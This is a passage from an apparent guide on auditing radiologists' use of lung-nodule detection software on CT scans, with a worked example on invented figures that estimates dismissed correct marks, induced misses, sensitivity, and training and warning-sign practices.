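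Recording both readings also shows the direction of each change. Of the 12 changes to follow-up advice in the experiment by Ewals and colleagues, seven made wrong advice correct, one made correct advice wrong, and four replaced wrong advice with other wrong advice. Reporting only the net improvement of six would have hidden the one harmful change.

Hospitals where senior radiologists already review junior radiologists' reports can use those reviews to track errors with little extra work. *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* compared junior and senior radiologists' reports before and after hospitals introduced nodule software. At one hospital, the junior radiologists' miss rate fell from 8.4% to 5.2%, but their false-positive rate rose from 2.4% to 9.8%. The check can miss errors, because a senior radiologist who sees the same software output may make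 the same mistake.

For a fairer check, two experienced radiologists should review the scans without knowing what the first radiologist decided or where the software put its marks. They can consult later scans to see whether a spot grew. The department should review every withdrawn finding and every finding the software did not mark, because these groups are small. It can take random samples of the dismissed marks and the scans on which neither the radiologist nor the software found anything.

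### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A department reads 10,000 CT scans in a year and shows the marks after the radiologist's own reading. To keep the sums simple, each scan has at most one mark or finding, and only actionable nodules count. If reviewers check a sample from a group,

estimated nodules in the group = nodules in the sample × scans in the group ÷ scans in the sample.

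| Software and radiologist | Scans | Reviewed | Real nodules in the sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked, already found by the radiologist | 600 | 120 | 100 | 500 |
| Marked, added by the radiologist afterwards | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Marked, dismissed | 2,300 | 460 | 12 | 60 |
| Unmarked, reported by the radiologist | 200 | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Unmarked, finding withdrawn | 100 | 100 | 15 | 15 |
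| Unmarked, nothing found at any point | 6,700 | 670 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,650 | 311 | 795 |

There were 120 useful marks, of which the radiologists accepted 60 and dismissed 60, so

dismissal rate for useful marks = 60 ÷ (60 + 60) = 50%.

An estimated 2,240 of the 2,300 dismissals were right, and only 60 (2.6%) were of marks on real nodules. The estimate is rough because it is based on 12 nodules found in a sample of 460. The whole group could plausibly contain anywhere from about 30 to 105, which puts the dismissal rate between about 34% and 64%.

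The final reports omitted 115 of the 795 nodules: the 60 that the software marked but radiologists dismissed, the 15 that radiologists withdrew, and the 40 that neither the radiologist nor the software found. The reports included the other 680, a sensitivity of 86%. The software marked 620, or 78%.

If the department had not sampled the 6,700 scans on which neither the radiologist nor the software found anything, it would have counted only 75 misses among 755 nodules. Sensitivity would have appeared to be 90% for the reports and 82% for the software. If the department had reviewed only scans with marks, the software would have appeared to find every nodule. Scans on which the radiologist and the software agree therefore still need checking, because the log doesn't record a disagreement when both miss a nodule.

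### Counting misses caused by silence

The radiologist found the 15 withdrawn nodules but then left them out, probably because the software had not marked them. Fifteen is a minimum for misses caused by the absence of a mark, because the count excludes any nodules that this absence led the radiologist to overlook entirely.

To estimate those misses, the department could compare two randomly chosen groups of scans, one with the marks visible from the start and one with the radiologist's own reading first. For nodules that the software did not mark,

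induced misses = misses with the marks visible from the start − misses in the radiologist's own first reading.

In the example, radiologists who read the scans before seeing the marks overlooked 40 of the 175 unmarked nodules (23%). Suppose that in another 10,000 scans, read with the marks visible, they missed 70 of 175 unmarked nodules (40%). The difference of 30 would be the number of induced misses. This assumes that radiologists search as well before the marks appear as they would without software, but knowing that marks will follow could make them less thorough.

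Routine data would rarely reveal a difference of this size, because reviewers would have to reread more than 6,000 scans from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A test on past scans is far more efficient. The department could collect 100 nodules that the software left unmarked, mix them with other scans, and have its radiologists read them with and without the output. The same difference would appear as about 23 misses against 40. The log is a practical way to measure dismissed correct marks, but measuring induced misses requires an occasional test of this kind.

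### Using the log for training

The log also supplies the teaching cases that were rare in De Boo's experiment. A department could collect correct marks that its radiologists dismissed and mix them with false marks that look similar. The false marks are important because a session of only missed cancers would teach radiologists to accept every mark. After a short tutorial on the types of nodules the software tends to miss, radiologists could also practise on nodules it left unmarked.

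Individual scores need more caution. If ten radiologists shared the 120 useful marks equally, each would have 12 in a year. A radiologist who dismisses half of such marks in the long run would, by chance, usually dismiss between three and nine of those 12. It makes more sense to show radiologists their own disputed cases and to calculate rates for the whole department, or for one person over several years.

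Managers should also keep the log separate from decisions about pay or discipline. Radiologists who expect overrides to count against them can avoid them by accepting marks they disagree with, which would reduce the number of overrides in the log but make the reports less accurate.

| Warning sign | What to check | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections fall and reviewers find more accepted false marks | Whether radiologists still look at each mark critically | Show marks only after the radiologist's own reading, and discuss accepted false marks |
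| Most marks are dismissed without being opened | The share of marks that are false | Raise the threshold or hide very small nodules |
| Radiologists dismiss nearly all correct marks on faint nodules | Whether other radiologists recognise those nodules | Practise on faint nodules and similar false marks |
| More findings are withdrawn, especially hazy nodules | How many such nodules the software marks | Tell radiologists the figure for that type of nodule |
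| The number of marks per scan changes suddenly | Software updates, new scanners, slice thickness | Run the software on a fixed set of old scans and compare |
| Radiologists report fewer small nodules when the software is off | Whether a review confirms that they missed real ones | Allow more time or add a second reader for the first weeks |

After any of these responses, the department should measure the result on new scans and compare it with the results of radiologists who had no extra training. If it trains only those with the worst figures, most of them will do better the next year even if the training had no effect.
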